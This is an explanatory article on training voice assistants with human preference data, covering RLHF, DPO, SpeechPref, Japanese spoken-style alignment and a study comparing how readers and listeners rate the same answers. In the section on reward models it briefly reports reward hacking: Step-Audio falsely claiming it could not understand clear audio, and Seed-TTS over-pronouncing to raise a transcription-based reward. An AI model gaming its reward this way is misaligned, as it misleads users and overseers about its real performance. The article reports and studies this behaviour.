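# Aligning spoken AI responses with human preferences

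## How talking AI systems are built and trained on preferences

Voice assistants such as ChatGPT Voice, Siri and Alexa answer people aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including those who use dictation. Developers align recent voice assistants with human preferences much as they do written chatbots. People compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they chose. In most of these comparisons, people read the responses on a screen. Few studies have directly tested whether people prefer the same responses when they hear them.

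### Three designs

The oldest design, called a cascaded system, is a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech (TTS) software reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. A cascade's main advantage is that it can use the strongest text model available. Its weakness is that only text passes from one program to the next. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, gives the example of a user who asks what to do about a phone that won't turn on. The transcript is the same whether the user sounds cheerful, perhaps because they are looking forward to a new phone, or sad, which calls for sympathy and advice on repairs. Some builders compensate for this by giving the text model a reading of the speaker's emotion, or by having it write style labels such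 as "cheerful" or "fast" for the TTS software to follow.

Each handoff also adds delay, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), and developers often have to work out for themselves what happens when a user interrupts, pauses or changes direction.

A speech-to-speech model, which many papers call "end-to-end", takes in audio and produces audio with no separate text model in between. The user's tone can therefore reach the part of the system that determines what to say, and that part can shape the tone of the reply. Some of these models still write out a transcript and a text reply internally before they speak, which blurs the boundary with the cascade. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains one of this kind. The speech-to-speech design has the potential to be more expressive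 than a cascade, but according to *WavAlign* (2026), open-source versions often disappoint in both intelligence and expressiveness.

A speech-to-speech model does not automatically learn when to talk. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode used such a model but still took turns, treating silence as the end of the user's turn. OpenAI later acknowledged that a short pause for thought or some background noise could make it talk at the wrong moment.

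A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. One common design, described by Arora and colleagues, divides time into short blocks of fixed length. The model takes in a block of the user's audio, produces the next block of its own output, and repeats. The user can interrupt mid-sentence, and the model can say "mhmm" without taking over the conversation. Moshi, an open model from 2024, is full-duplex, and so is OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, which has run ChatGPT Voice since July 2026. GPT-Live-1 passes harder questions to a text model in the background, so even the newest design can end up speaking words from a model trained to write for readers. To guard against this, OpenAI's sample code for developers includes the instruction "Reply in two short spoken sentences" in the request to the background system.

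### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method for training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. RLHF is now one of several training stages, along with training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results. It mainly affects style, including tone, format and other qualities that people can recognize more easily than they can specify.

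The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater preferred. Pairs have an advantage over marks out of ten. People struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently but can reliably say which of two outputs is better, as Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, point out. To turn such choices into numbers, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

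P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Here r_i and r_j are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. If the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so raters should pick the first response about 73 times in 100. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95.

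A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. Its scores are meaningless before training. For each pair of responses, the training error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the rater chose the response with the score of 2 and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. As training reduces this error over thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect what raters tend to prefer, and the reward model can then score responses that no person has judged.

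The language model now trains to raise those scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier version. The penalty is important because the scores only approximate what people want, and training tends to favor responses that score well where the approximation is wrong. For example, a review by Broukhim and colleagues describes a voice model, Step-Audio, that began asking users to repeat themselves or saying it could not understand clear audio. Its developers added such replies to the reward model's training data as rejected responses. A speech generator called Seed-TTS, whose reward depended partly on how accurately software could transcribe its speech, slowed down and over-pronounced its words, which made it sound less natural.

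Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimizing this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The prompt is x, the response the rater preferred is y_w (w for "winner"), and the other response is y_l. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y given prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Each fraction measures how much more likely training has made a response. β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the frozen copy, σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)) from the Bradley–Terry formula, and E is the average over all pairs.

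The DPO loss replaces the score r in the earlier formula with β times the logarithm of the fraction. Rafailov and colleagues derived this substitution by starting from the RLHF objective, including the drift penalty, and finding the optimal model for any given reward. Solving that equation for the reward expresses it in terms of the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term is very hard to compute, but it cancels because it is the same for both responses and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards.

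At the start of training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. Training adjusts the model most on pairs that it currently ranks in the wrong order.

Speech models can use the same loss. Arora and colleagues apply it to spoken replies. For a full-duplex model, they add up the log-probabilities of all the blocks in a reply, so that one judgment of the whole reply adjusts the probability of every block. In the loss, y_w is the response the rater preferred, whether the rater read it or heard it. A model trained on readers' choices will therefore move toward what readers like, even if its output is only speech.

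### What changes when the answer is spoken

Lambert illustrates the style of modern models with a question about how to sleep better. An early language model replies in one plain sentence that advises going to bed at the same time each night, avoiding late caffeine, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. A modern model's answer has a title, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for daily habits, and arrows from each habit to its benefit. This format is easy to scan on a screen. In speech, the headings and arrows are either lost or heard as noise, and the listener has to keep half a dozen tips in mind.

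Listeners have to take in speech in order and at the speaker's pace, without skimming or skipping ahead. Raters in a study can replay a recording, but people in a conversation have to ask again if they miss something. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites earlier work which found that listening to speech also takes more mental effort than reading. Speech makes preferences harder to collect too, because raters of text often see both responses side by side, while listeners must hear one after the other, and the order can affect which one they prefer.

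A person can also like or dislike the words, sound and timing of a spoken response separately. The words can be correct but unfit for speech. *Ready to Speak* (2026) treats this as a preference problem and pairs replies that suit text-to-speech with replies full of symbols, abbreviations, numeric shorthand or raw web addresses. Sound covers the voice, its clarity and the feeling it conveys. Timing, which has almost no equivalent in written answers, covers how soon a reply starts, whether it cuts the user off and whether it stops when the user interrupts.

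Some of these qualities can be separated in training. Arora and colleagues built 165,700 preference pairs in four sets: 51,100 on meaning, 32,000 on audio quality, 61,000 on intelligibility and 21,600 on how well the emotion matched that of a human speaker. In pairs about sound, both recordings had the same text, so the loss could not reward better wording by accident. Training on a single set mainly improved that set's target quality, while training on the sets together improved both meaning and naturalness. However, software chose the preferred response in every pair, and none of the sets covers timing. For timing, Arora and colleagues point to ORISE, a separate system that learns turn-taking from rule-based rewards.

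*Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) applies a similar separation to human labels. Its annotators compare two spoken responses on content, voice quality and paralinguistics (roughly, how the speaker says something rather than what they say) before giving an overall verdict. The separate comparisons again leave out timing.

### A thin literature, now growing

Until recently, there was little research to draw on. Broukhim and colleagues published a systematic review in November 2025. On March 19 of that year, they had searched six leading machine-learning and acoustics venues and a large preprint archive, and they also followed up promising citations. They screened roughly 500 papers (116 from the venues, 345 preprints and 60 cited works) and found 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Fifteen of these were about analyzing emotion, nine about generating audio, five about other kinds of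 speech processing and one about audio retrieval.

Work before 2021 mostly used rankings to teach software to recognize emotion, because models learned better from comparisons between clips than from ratings of single clips. From 2021, the focus shifted to generating speech, music and other sounds, using RLHF and DPO, which were borrowed from work on text models. Only three of the review's thirty papers aligned speech models, and by the review's classification, none relied on people comparing spoken answers. Two used comparisons of text that a model had produced from audio input. The third, SpeechAlign, built its pairs on the assumption that real recordings are better than synthetic audio.

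The count of thirty is probably somewhat low. A single reviewer did the screening, only the most-cited preprints qualified, and the final search string left out "speech" and "spoken" because they returned too many irrelevant results. Even so, the review seems unlikely to have missed a large body of listening-based preference research.

Work has picked up since that search. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DPO to move a Japanese model from a written to a spoken style, and *SDiaReward* (2026) covers reward modeling and benchmarking for spoken dialogue. By November 2026, there were enough reward models for speech to compare them with each other. *REAL* (2026), whose model judges how lifelike a voice sounds, reports better accuracy than two open-source models, SpeechJudge and UniSRM.

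### Turning readers' preferences into audio

Having people listen to and judge spoken responses is slow and costly, and large collections of text preferences already exist. Many projects therefore keep the readers' choices, convert the responses to audio with text-to-speech (TTS), and treat the result as preference data for speech. Broukhim and colleagues (2026) call TTS conversion the standard approach.

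*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of AI judges for speech, built a test set from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 text conversations in which users had voted for the better of two answers. The study kept the two-turn conversations, used GPT-4o-mini to remove those that did not resemble speech, and voiced each question and both answers with text-to-speech. The resulting set has 7,800 items. This approach rests on the paper's stated assumption that some conversations suit both text and speech. The judging criteria also come from text evaluation. The instructions for this set tell the AI judge to consider depth and level of detail, and to ignore the voice.

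A filter of this kind can detect tables, code and web addresses, but it misses pairs in which both answers are speakable and the reader chose the longer one when a listener would have chosen the shorter. The labels on these pairs are wrong for speech, and training on them pushes the model toward longer answers than listeners want.

Developers use similar conversions to make benchmarks and training dialogues. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) adapted MultiChallenge, a text benchmark for long conversations, by dropping items with too many formulas, tables or web addresses and converting the rest to speech. *FlexiSLM* (2026) uses 1.4 million synthetic spoken exchanges, but it took the replies from a model that already speaks, because that model's answers are short and free of bullet points, code blocks and long lists. Avoiding the worst of the written style from the start seems wiser than filtering it out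 later.

In the other direction, *Align-SLM* (2024) transcribes a model's speech and has a text model pick the better continuation, on the grounds that human listening would take too much time and money. Because the text model sees only the transcript, it can't assess sound or timing.

Text-to-speech (TTS) conversion at least lets people hear the words. Because it usually gives both answers the same voice and leaves out timing, it is a fairly easy test of whether preferences carry over from text to speech. If listeners and readers disagree even under these conditions, preference labels collected from readers are unreliable for speech. Broukhim and colleagues considered this an open question and tested it by giving identical responses to one group as text and to another as audio.

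## SpeechPref: 20,000 comparisons made by listening

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) compared reading with listening before Broukhim and colleagues did. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, the team, from the University of Southern California and Amazon, had people rate the same answers in both forms, then gathered about 20,000 preference pairs from raters who only heard the responses. They named the dataset SpeechPref, presented it as the first set of preferences based on speech, and trained two small language models on it. Those models are long out of date and their scores matter little now, but the survey and the dataset are still relevant to what listeners want.

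### The same answers read and heard

The survey drew on Dolly-15K, a public collection of requests and answers written by people. Cho and colleagues removed requests that users were unlikely to make to a voice assistant, such as those for code or for a summary of an attached article. They kept questions like why camels can survive so long without water and how to start running. They picked 80 of the remaining requests at random, had GPT-4 answer them, and converted the answers to audio with Amazon's text-to-speech service. Three people rated each answer. Every rater worked with both text and audio, in random order, and in the audio version the survey questions appeared only after the recording finished.

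Raters scored six qualities from 0 to 2. The averages were:

| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Informativeness | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Understandability | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The falls in the scores for informativeness, length and understandability are statistically significant, and the fall for length is the largest. A low score for length could mean that an answer was too short or too long, but about 90% of these scores went to answers that were too long. Similarly, 87.5% of the low scores for informativeness went to answers with too much information.

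The survey suggests that speech changes how people feel about the form of an answer, but it can't really show that speech leaves their view of its substance unchanged. Readers had already given GPT-4's answers almost full marks for relevance, helpfulness and correctness, which left hardly any room for a difference to show. Participants also rated one answer at a time. Even if two answers both score 1.95 for helpfulness, people might still rank them differently when listening than when reading, and a preference pair records that ranking.

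Using the same raters for both forms helps because a harsh rater is harsh in both. But the raters could probably guess what the study was about, and many people already expect long spoken answers to be tiresome.

The team measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raters agreed least about length, with an alpha of 0.60 for text and 0.56 for audio, so a single target length is unlikely to suit every listener. Length was also the quality that changed most between text and audio.

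The alphas for relevance, helpfulness and correctness run from 0.91 to 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with the average ratings. The relevance of spoken answers, for example, has a reported alpha of 0.98 and an average that rounds to 2.00. With 240 ratings, that average allows at most one rating of 1. Alpha would be 0 with one such rating and undefined with none. The team may have calculated agreement in some other way, but I would put little weight on these alphas.

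### How listeners compared the pairs

For a model to learn what suits speech, the two responses in a pair had to differ in how well they suited it. Cho and colleagues therefore wrote four system prompts, standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In the simplest, they told the model only that it was a voice assistant. In another they asked for compact, colloquial answers, in a third for language below a fifth-grade reading level, and in the most detailed they listed many rules for speech. They gave each prompt to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Falcon 7B at three levels of randomness. Together with Dolly's original human answer, this gave 37 sources of responses and 666 possible pairings.

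Raters never saw the text and had to listen to the request and both responses in full before choosing. The responses played in random order. Raters may still favor the response they heard last, but the random order keeps that from helping one kind of response more than another. They marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, which counted as a tie, and wrote a short explanation.

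Seventy-one people from English-speaking countries annotated the data. Each began with ten trial items that the researchers had also labeled. Raters went on to larger batches if their explanations made sense and their agreement with the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.6. The others received feedback and tried again until they passed. At first, the instructions left raters free to decide what "suitable for speech" meant. Some found this too open, so the researchers added a list of criteria that raters could consult.

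This training probably made the labels more consistent, but it also means that SpeechPref records the choices of listeners who had learned to agree with the researchers, which are not quite the same as the preferences of untrained users. It is hard to know how consistent the labels are, because the agreement figures in the appendix come from the survey of 80 prompts, not the 20,000 comparisons.

*Ready to Speak*, from NAVER LABS Europe, also objects that the labels mix helpfulness with suitability for speech. With 37 sources, a pair could set GPT-4 against the much weaker Falcon, and a listener who picked GPT-4's answer might have done so because it was right, because it was easy to follow, or both. This is not a great problem for a company that wants one overall verdict on its assistant, since users care about both, but it is a serious one for anyone who wants to know how listening itself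 changes preferences. SpeechPref has no readers' choices on the same pairs, so there is no way to tell which of the listeners' choices readers would also have made.

### Rules from radio

The most detailed of the four prompts started from radio journalism, where people have spent decades writing for listeners who can't look back. Cho and colleagues took their rules mainly from two books, Jonathan Kern's guide to audio journalism at NPR and Jessica Abel's *Out on the Wire*. The rules that carry over to other subjects are:

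- Use simple words, give each idea its own sentence, and put the subject near the beginning.
- Avoid word order that nobody uses in conversation, such as "I today went shopping."
- Avoid hyphenated adjectives such as "mineral-rich."
- Go easy on names and numbers.
- Avoid tongue twisters and heavy alliteration.

The team based the prompt's instructions about length on the survey. The model has to be compact without losing key information and, if an answer needs many steps, give only the first three to five and ask whether the user is ready for more. The team then tried the prompt on 20 sample requests and added a ban on parentheses, lists and anything else that can't be pronounced. A longer version of the prompt also includes sample answers that the team edited by hand.

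Later developers have written similar rules, though not always with the same priorities. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which presents a speech-to-speech model, includes a prompt for rewriting written answers as speech. The prompt also specifies short clauses and sentences, but it encourages light redundancy, with phrases such as "in short," and puts the reasoning before the answer when a question is complex. Repetition helps a listener who missed something the first time but makes the answer longer, and radio rules alone don't determine how to balance the two.

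### Training on the comparisons

The team trained two open models, Falcon 7B Instruct and OLMo 7B Instruct, chosen because the license allowed it. They used DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm for which they trained a reward model on SpeechPref.

With PPO, the versions of the model with the highest reward sometimes produced broken text or repeated one pattern of response, so the researchers had to read samples and pick a usable version partly by hand. The main results use DPO, which did slightly better than PPO on OLMo and tied with it on Falcon in a direct comparison.

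For the final tests, listeners compared 60 pairs of responses for each match-up. The baseline was usually the same model, untrained and given only the plainest prompt. Prompting and DPO each beat it, and the combination of DPO, the detailed prompt and the sample answers did best. Responses from that combination won or tied in 76.2% of comparisons on average, according to the abstract of Cho and colleagues' EMNLP paper; the figure in the preprint's introduction is 75.3%. Both figures count ties as successes, and the untrained model still won about a quarter of the time.

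The benefit of adding training to a good prompt is less certain. The DPO version led the same model with only the prompt and sample answers by 19.2 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Over 60 pairs, a 10-point lead is about six more wins than losses, which could well be due to chance.

The team could prompt GPT-4 but not train it. With a page of instructions, GPT-4 gave responses that won or tied against its ordinary ones 88.3% of the time. It also beat the best trained version of Falcon, a weaker model, by 10 points, even though 13.6% of its responses still contained lists or other unpronounceable material, compared with 1.2% of Falcon's. The experiment doesn't show how much a strong model would gain from training on the same 20,000 comparisons.

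### Do listeners just want shorter answers?

The survey's complaints about length suggest a simple recipe, which is to cut. Average word counts from the experiments show that the recipe is incomplete:

| Version | OLMo | Falcon | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 211 | 45 | 182 |
| Detailed prompt | 141 | 40 | 37 |
| Detailed prompt and sample answers | 109 | 48 | 40 |
| DPO only | 175 | 41 | – |
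| DPO, detailed prompt and sample answers | 96 | 51 | – |

OLMo's best version used fewer than half as many words as the original. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, its answers went from about 84 seconds to 38. Falcon's original answers took 18 seconds, and its best version used six more words. That increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the original figure, so it may not be real, but shorter answers clearly don't explain why listeners preferred Falcon's best version.

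Falcon's wording became easier. Its score for Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence and word length, rose from about 50 to 70, where higher is easier. OLMo's score stayed near 51, but its responses became shorter and lost most of their unpronounceable characters. Each model seems to have improved where it had been worst, which fits the view that listeners want enough information in an easy form and object to length beyond that.

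The raters' explanations also suggest that listeners liked fuller answers. When they preferred GPT-4 to the trained Falcon, greater completeness was a factor in 52% of cases. Asked which nation had once ruled Goa, Falcon answered only "Portugal," and the listener preferred a longer reply with some background. These results don't measure length bias, because the longer responses may also have been better. Broukhim and colleagues later examined that bias separately in readers and listeners.

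*Ready to Speak* shows how a model can learn to give longer answers without any listener asking for them. Its preferred responses spell out prices and abbreviations, which makes them longer on the page. For example, "$3.45" is one written word, and "three dollars and forty-five cents" is five. Both take about the same time to say aloud, provided the software reads the symbols correctly. The paper's best training method, FaST, scores responses on 40 named features and fine-tunes the model on those with the highest totals. FaST learned from the paper's preference pairs to penalize brevity, and its answers became longer than those of the other methods.

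Fourteen listeners nevertheless rated FaST's spoken answers at 68 out of 100, against 56 for DPO and 51 for prompting alone. They judged how natural the words sounded aloud, not whether they would want to hear such answers every day. The method was not flawless, and one of its answers gave the price of a slice of banana bread as "three point forty-five dollars."

### What the comparisons leave out

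SpeechPref covers the wording of single answers. It does not cover pitch, speed, tone of voice, or anything after the first reply.

The second omission affects how to interpret one of the study's successes. A better follow-up question played a part in 37% of the cases where listeners preferred the trained Falcon to the one that was only prompted. Three of the five sample answers in the prompt end by asking whether the user would like to learn more, and Falcon came to do the same. Sometimes it asked without first answering the user. When a user wanted help avoiding credit card debt, it offered some tips, gave none, and asked whether the user would like to hear them. Listeners disliked replies like this one, but milder cases are harder to judge from a single turn, because raters, unlike users, don't have to answer an offer of more detail, wait, and listen again. Only a test with whole conversations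 could show whether people still like these offers by the tenth question.

Raters may also not notice when an answer has become less accurate. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) told models to give speech-friendly answers, following the guidelines from Cho and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.3% on grade-school arithmetic problems, and from 55.6% to 34.5% on SciBench, a set of college science problems. This is probably because these models work through a problem by writing out the steps, which is harder when they are told to be brief and avoid equations.

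Fine-tuning on speech-friendly answers did more damage, cutting SciBench accuracy by more than half in both models that the team fine-tuned. Yet when people listened to a sample of the SciBench answers, they rated the fine-tuned system 4.10 out of 5 on average for overall quality, and a system that reasoned step by step 4.08. The raters were told to consider naturalness, conciseness and ease of understanding. Nobody asked them to check the science, and most listeners couldn't have done so.

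As a remedy, Woo and colleagues propose letting one model reason in ordinary text while a smaller one turns the reasoning into speech-friendly sentences as it arrives. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reasoning model, accuracy on the arithmetic problems stayed at about 92.7%, and the average answer shrank from 154 words to 44. SciBench accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.3%. The first speakable sentence took about 3 seconds, compared with 8.5 if the smaller model waited for the reasoning to finish. Three seconds is still a long silence in conversation, so the team suggests filling it with a phrase such as "Let me think."

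### From written to spoken Japanese

Written and spoken Japanese differ more than written and spoken English do. Natural spoken Japanese calls for polite verb forms, simpler sentences, and sentence-ending particles that signal the speaker's intent. An answer in correct written Japanese can sound stiff or even rude when a machine reads it aloud. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, from the Tokyo company SB Intuitions, applies preference training to this problem. Its model takes in speech but replies in text, which separate software reads aloud.

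The team trained on a weighted mix of the DPO loss and a loss that rewarded the model for reproducing the preferred response. Giving DPO most of the weight generally worked better, which suggests the model learned more from the contrast between written and spoken style than from copying good examples.

No test of spoken style existed in Japanese, so the team made one, SpokenElyza, from a set of 100 written tasks. They discarded tasks that make no sense aloud, such as writing emails, and had a language model, gpt-oss-120B, rewrite the reference answers for speech. A native speaker then listened to each answer and corrected it where necessary. The team dropped two items whose answers were still too long, which left 34. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, grades responses from 1 to 5. Accurate responses get a 3 if they are in written style, a 4 if they are in natural spoken style, and a 5 if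 they are exceptionally easy to listen to.

| Version | SpokenElyza score | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.91 | 326 |
| With a prompt for spoken style | 2.94 | 66 |
| With preference training | 2.97 | 302 |
| With both | 3.44 | 78 |

Neither the prompt nor the training raised the score much by itself, but together they raised it by about half a point. The prompt alone cut four-fifths of the words and barely changed the score, so brevity was not enough, as with Falcon. The team suspects that prompting alone made answers too short. On the original written tasks, preference training lowered the score slightly, from 3.97 to 3.78, which could be partly because the test was designed for written answers. The size of the gain on SpokenElyza is uncertain because the test has only 34 items and no margin of error is given. Even the best average is below 4, the score for natural speech.

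No Japanese listener supplied any of the preferences. Some came from SpeechPref, which the team translated from English. People had chosen those preferences by listening to English, and a choice that depended on rhythm or a clumsy phrase may no longer hold in Japanese. For the other two sources, the model wrote several responses to each request and gpt-oss-120B scored them for speech-suitability. From the larger of these, a set of translated instructions, the team kept only pairs in which the better response scored at least 90 out of 100 and more than 1.5 times as much as the worse one. The model was therefore trained largely on one AI's ratings of spoken Japanese and graded by another AI, with a single native listener checking the reference answers.

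## The San Diego experiment: how reliably people rate speech and text

For *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim and colleagues at the University of California San Diego collected judgments of the same pairs from both readers and listeners, which SpeechPref lacks. Each answer received about nine ratings as text and about nine as speech. That is enough to check how much people within each group agree, which must be done before comparing the groups.

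### Answers from 2023, read or heard

The answers come from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's first message, and the one with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message. Participants scored each answer to their own messages by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect." The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but never showed it, because people who see their earlier scores tend to anchor later ones to them. Kirk and colleagues used scores instead of simple choices partly because scores also show how strong a preference is.

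The models were instructed to keep to 50 words so that length would not sway the scores. Some did not, but in the San Diego sample the median difference in length within a pair is only 103 characters, or six to seven seconds of speech. In 64 of the 100 pairs, the answers come from later in a conversation, where the same model wrote both answers and they tend to be similar. The models were frontier models in 2023, as *PRISM-X* (2026) notes, so the experiment is better evidence about how people judge answers than about what today's assistants say.

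In PRISM, participants held some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects, and some about anything they liked. Broukhim and colleagues used only the last kind, of which there are 3,113, and drew 100 exchanges at random. To vary the length, they took 25 of these from the tenth of exchanges whose answers differed most in length, by at least 449 characters. They left out offensive material. They used Kokoro, an open text-to-speech model, to turn all 200 answers into speech in the same neutral female voice, then checked every clip by ear and replaced the faulty ones.

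The team recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to read or listen. Twelve failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer to a sensible one, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each had 20 pairs to judge. Because nobody did both tasks, participants had less chance than those in Cho and colleagues' survey to guess that the study was comparing reading with listening. But this also meant comparing different people. The readers were older on average (45 against 40) and more of them had a degree (60% against 44%), though adjusting for education did not change the results.

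Both groups read the earlier conversation and the latest request on a screen. They then got the two answers one after the other, in an order the team balanced across raters. Listeners had to play each clip in full the first time and could then replay it as often as they liked, just as readers could reread. Everyone scored both answers on a slider like PRISM's, chose A, B or a tie, and could add a reason. Listeners also had a second slider for sound quality.

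When a listener's score for sound was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the score for the answer itself was about 7.8 points higher. The sound may have influenced how listeners judged the answer, or the other way around. Adjusting for sound quality barely changed the effects of length and order described below.

### How much one rating is worth

Slider scores differ because some answers are better than others, some raters are harsher than others, and personal taste and chance also affect the scores. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance, a measure of spread, that comes from differences between the answers. It would be 1 if all raters agreed on each answer's score, and 0 if the scores didn't depend on which answer was being rated.

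The team published this breakdown for 30 of the pairs. Among listeners, the total variance was 628.9. Differences between the answers accounted for 108.6 of it, differences in how harshly people rated for 163.5, and everything else for 356.8. The ICC is therefore 108.6 / 628.9, or 0.17, so more than four-fifths of the variation came from something other than the quality of the answer.

Agreement was better over all 100 pairs, but the paper gives two sets of figures. ICC(2,1), the reliability of a single rater, is 0.333 for audio and 0.295 for text in the main table, while an appendix note gives 0.312 and 0.241 as the published values. ICC(2,k), the reliability of the average of all the raters who judged an answer, is 0.821 for audio and 0.788 for text in the table, and 0.806 and 0.738 in the note. The "2" means that the model treats the raters as a random sample, so the results apply to similar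 people who did not take part.

An average is more reliable than a single score because the raters' quirks partly cancel. Averaging k raters leaves the variance between answers as it was and divides the rest by k, which leads to this formula:

ICC of an average = k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC)

Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula in *k-Rater Reliability*, using ratings of how similar two words are. They used only two ratings per item to predict the reliability of averages of up to 13 raters. They also measured that reliability directly by collecting the ratings twice and comparing the averages, and the predictions closely matched the measurements.

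For nine listeners and a single-rater ICC of 0.333, the formula gives 2.997 / 3.664, or 0.82. The other values in this table are likewise new arithmetic, not figures from the paper:

| Raters | Audio (main table) | Text (main table) | Audio (appendix) | Text (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Broukhim and colleagues interpret these values with a common rule of thumb from medical research. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and from 0.75 to 0.9 good. On this scale, reliability is poor with one rater, moderate with four and good with nine, though the appendix's figure for nine readers falls just short of good. Koo and Li also advise judging reliability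 by the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data, rather than by the single best estimate. In the main table, the interval for nine or so listeners is 0.787 to 0.841, entirely within the good range. For readers it is 0.748 to 0.811, with the lower end just inside the moderate range.

Listeners agreed with one another slightly more than readers did, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = .127 for one rater and .113 for the average). This result counts against the worry that ratings of speech are too erratic to use, though it doesn't prove that listeners and readers are equally reliable.

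The advice to use nine raters depends heavily on the answers being rated. On the 30 pairs broken down above, all from later in a conversation and excluding the longest trials, the single-rater ICC was 0.173 for listeners and 0.085 for readers. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 would take 15 listeners or 33 readers. Koo and Li warn that even with careful raters, the ICC can be low because the items hardly differ. This is likely when a developer compares two versions of one good model.

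A good ICC also doesn't guarantee that raters agree on which answer in a pair is better, which is the judgment most preference training uses. The ICC covers all the answers together, so it can be high because some questions received two good answers and others two bad ones. To check this on the same 30 pairs, the team repeatedly split each group of raters into random halves and compared which answer each half preferred. The halves agreed on 54% of pairs for readers and 56% for listeners, where chance would give 50%. Each half had only four or five people, and these pairs were unusually close. But if readers disagree this often with other readers, some of their disagreement with listeners has nothing to do with speech.

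### Why agreement on the labels looks like zero

The team also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that Cho and colleagues used. For the choice between A, B and a tie, alpha was 0.010 for audio and 0.031 for text, which looks as if the raters were guessing.

Most of this comes from how the labels work. "A" means the answer that came first, and the team varied the order. Suppose ten raters all prefer the same answer. Five hear it first and choose A, and five hear it second and choose B. Their labels split evenly, so alpha treats these unanimous raters as if they had chosen at random.

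A version of alpha that treats a tie as a smaller disagreement than the opposite choice gives 0.157 for audio and 0.217 for text. For the slider scores, alpha is 0.315 for audio and 0.228 for text. Listeners agreed with each other more than readers did on the scores but less on the choices, although neither difference is statistically significant. All of these values are low, since social scientists usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, but they describe individual raters rather than averages across raters.

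### The gap between winner and loser

Readers who chose A or B had scored the two answers an average of 41.7 points apart on the slider (median 34), compared with 27.9 points for listeners (median 20). When raters called a tie, the gap was 3.3 points for readers and 3.9 for listeners.

Broukhim and colleagues call this gap the decision threshold, but it is the typical distance between two scores once a rater has picked a winner, not a minimum that an answer has to clear. The distributions for readers and listeners overlap a good deal. If one such comparison is drawn at random from each group, the reader's gap is larger about 65% of the time.

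The difference matters to anyone who turns scores into preference pairs, because small gaps are mostly noise and it is natural to ignore them. Suppose a developer used to readers' scores counts a pair as a preference only if the gap is at least 25 points. If a reader gives two answers about removing a stain 82 and 50, the developer records a win for the first. If a listener also chooses the first but scores them 82 and 62, the developer records a tie. In the San Diego data, this cut-off would discard more than half of the listeners' real preferences, but fewer than half of the readers'. The training data would then make it look as if people rarely care which spoken answer they get.

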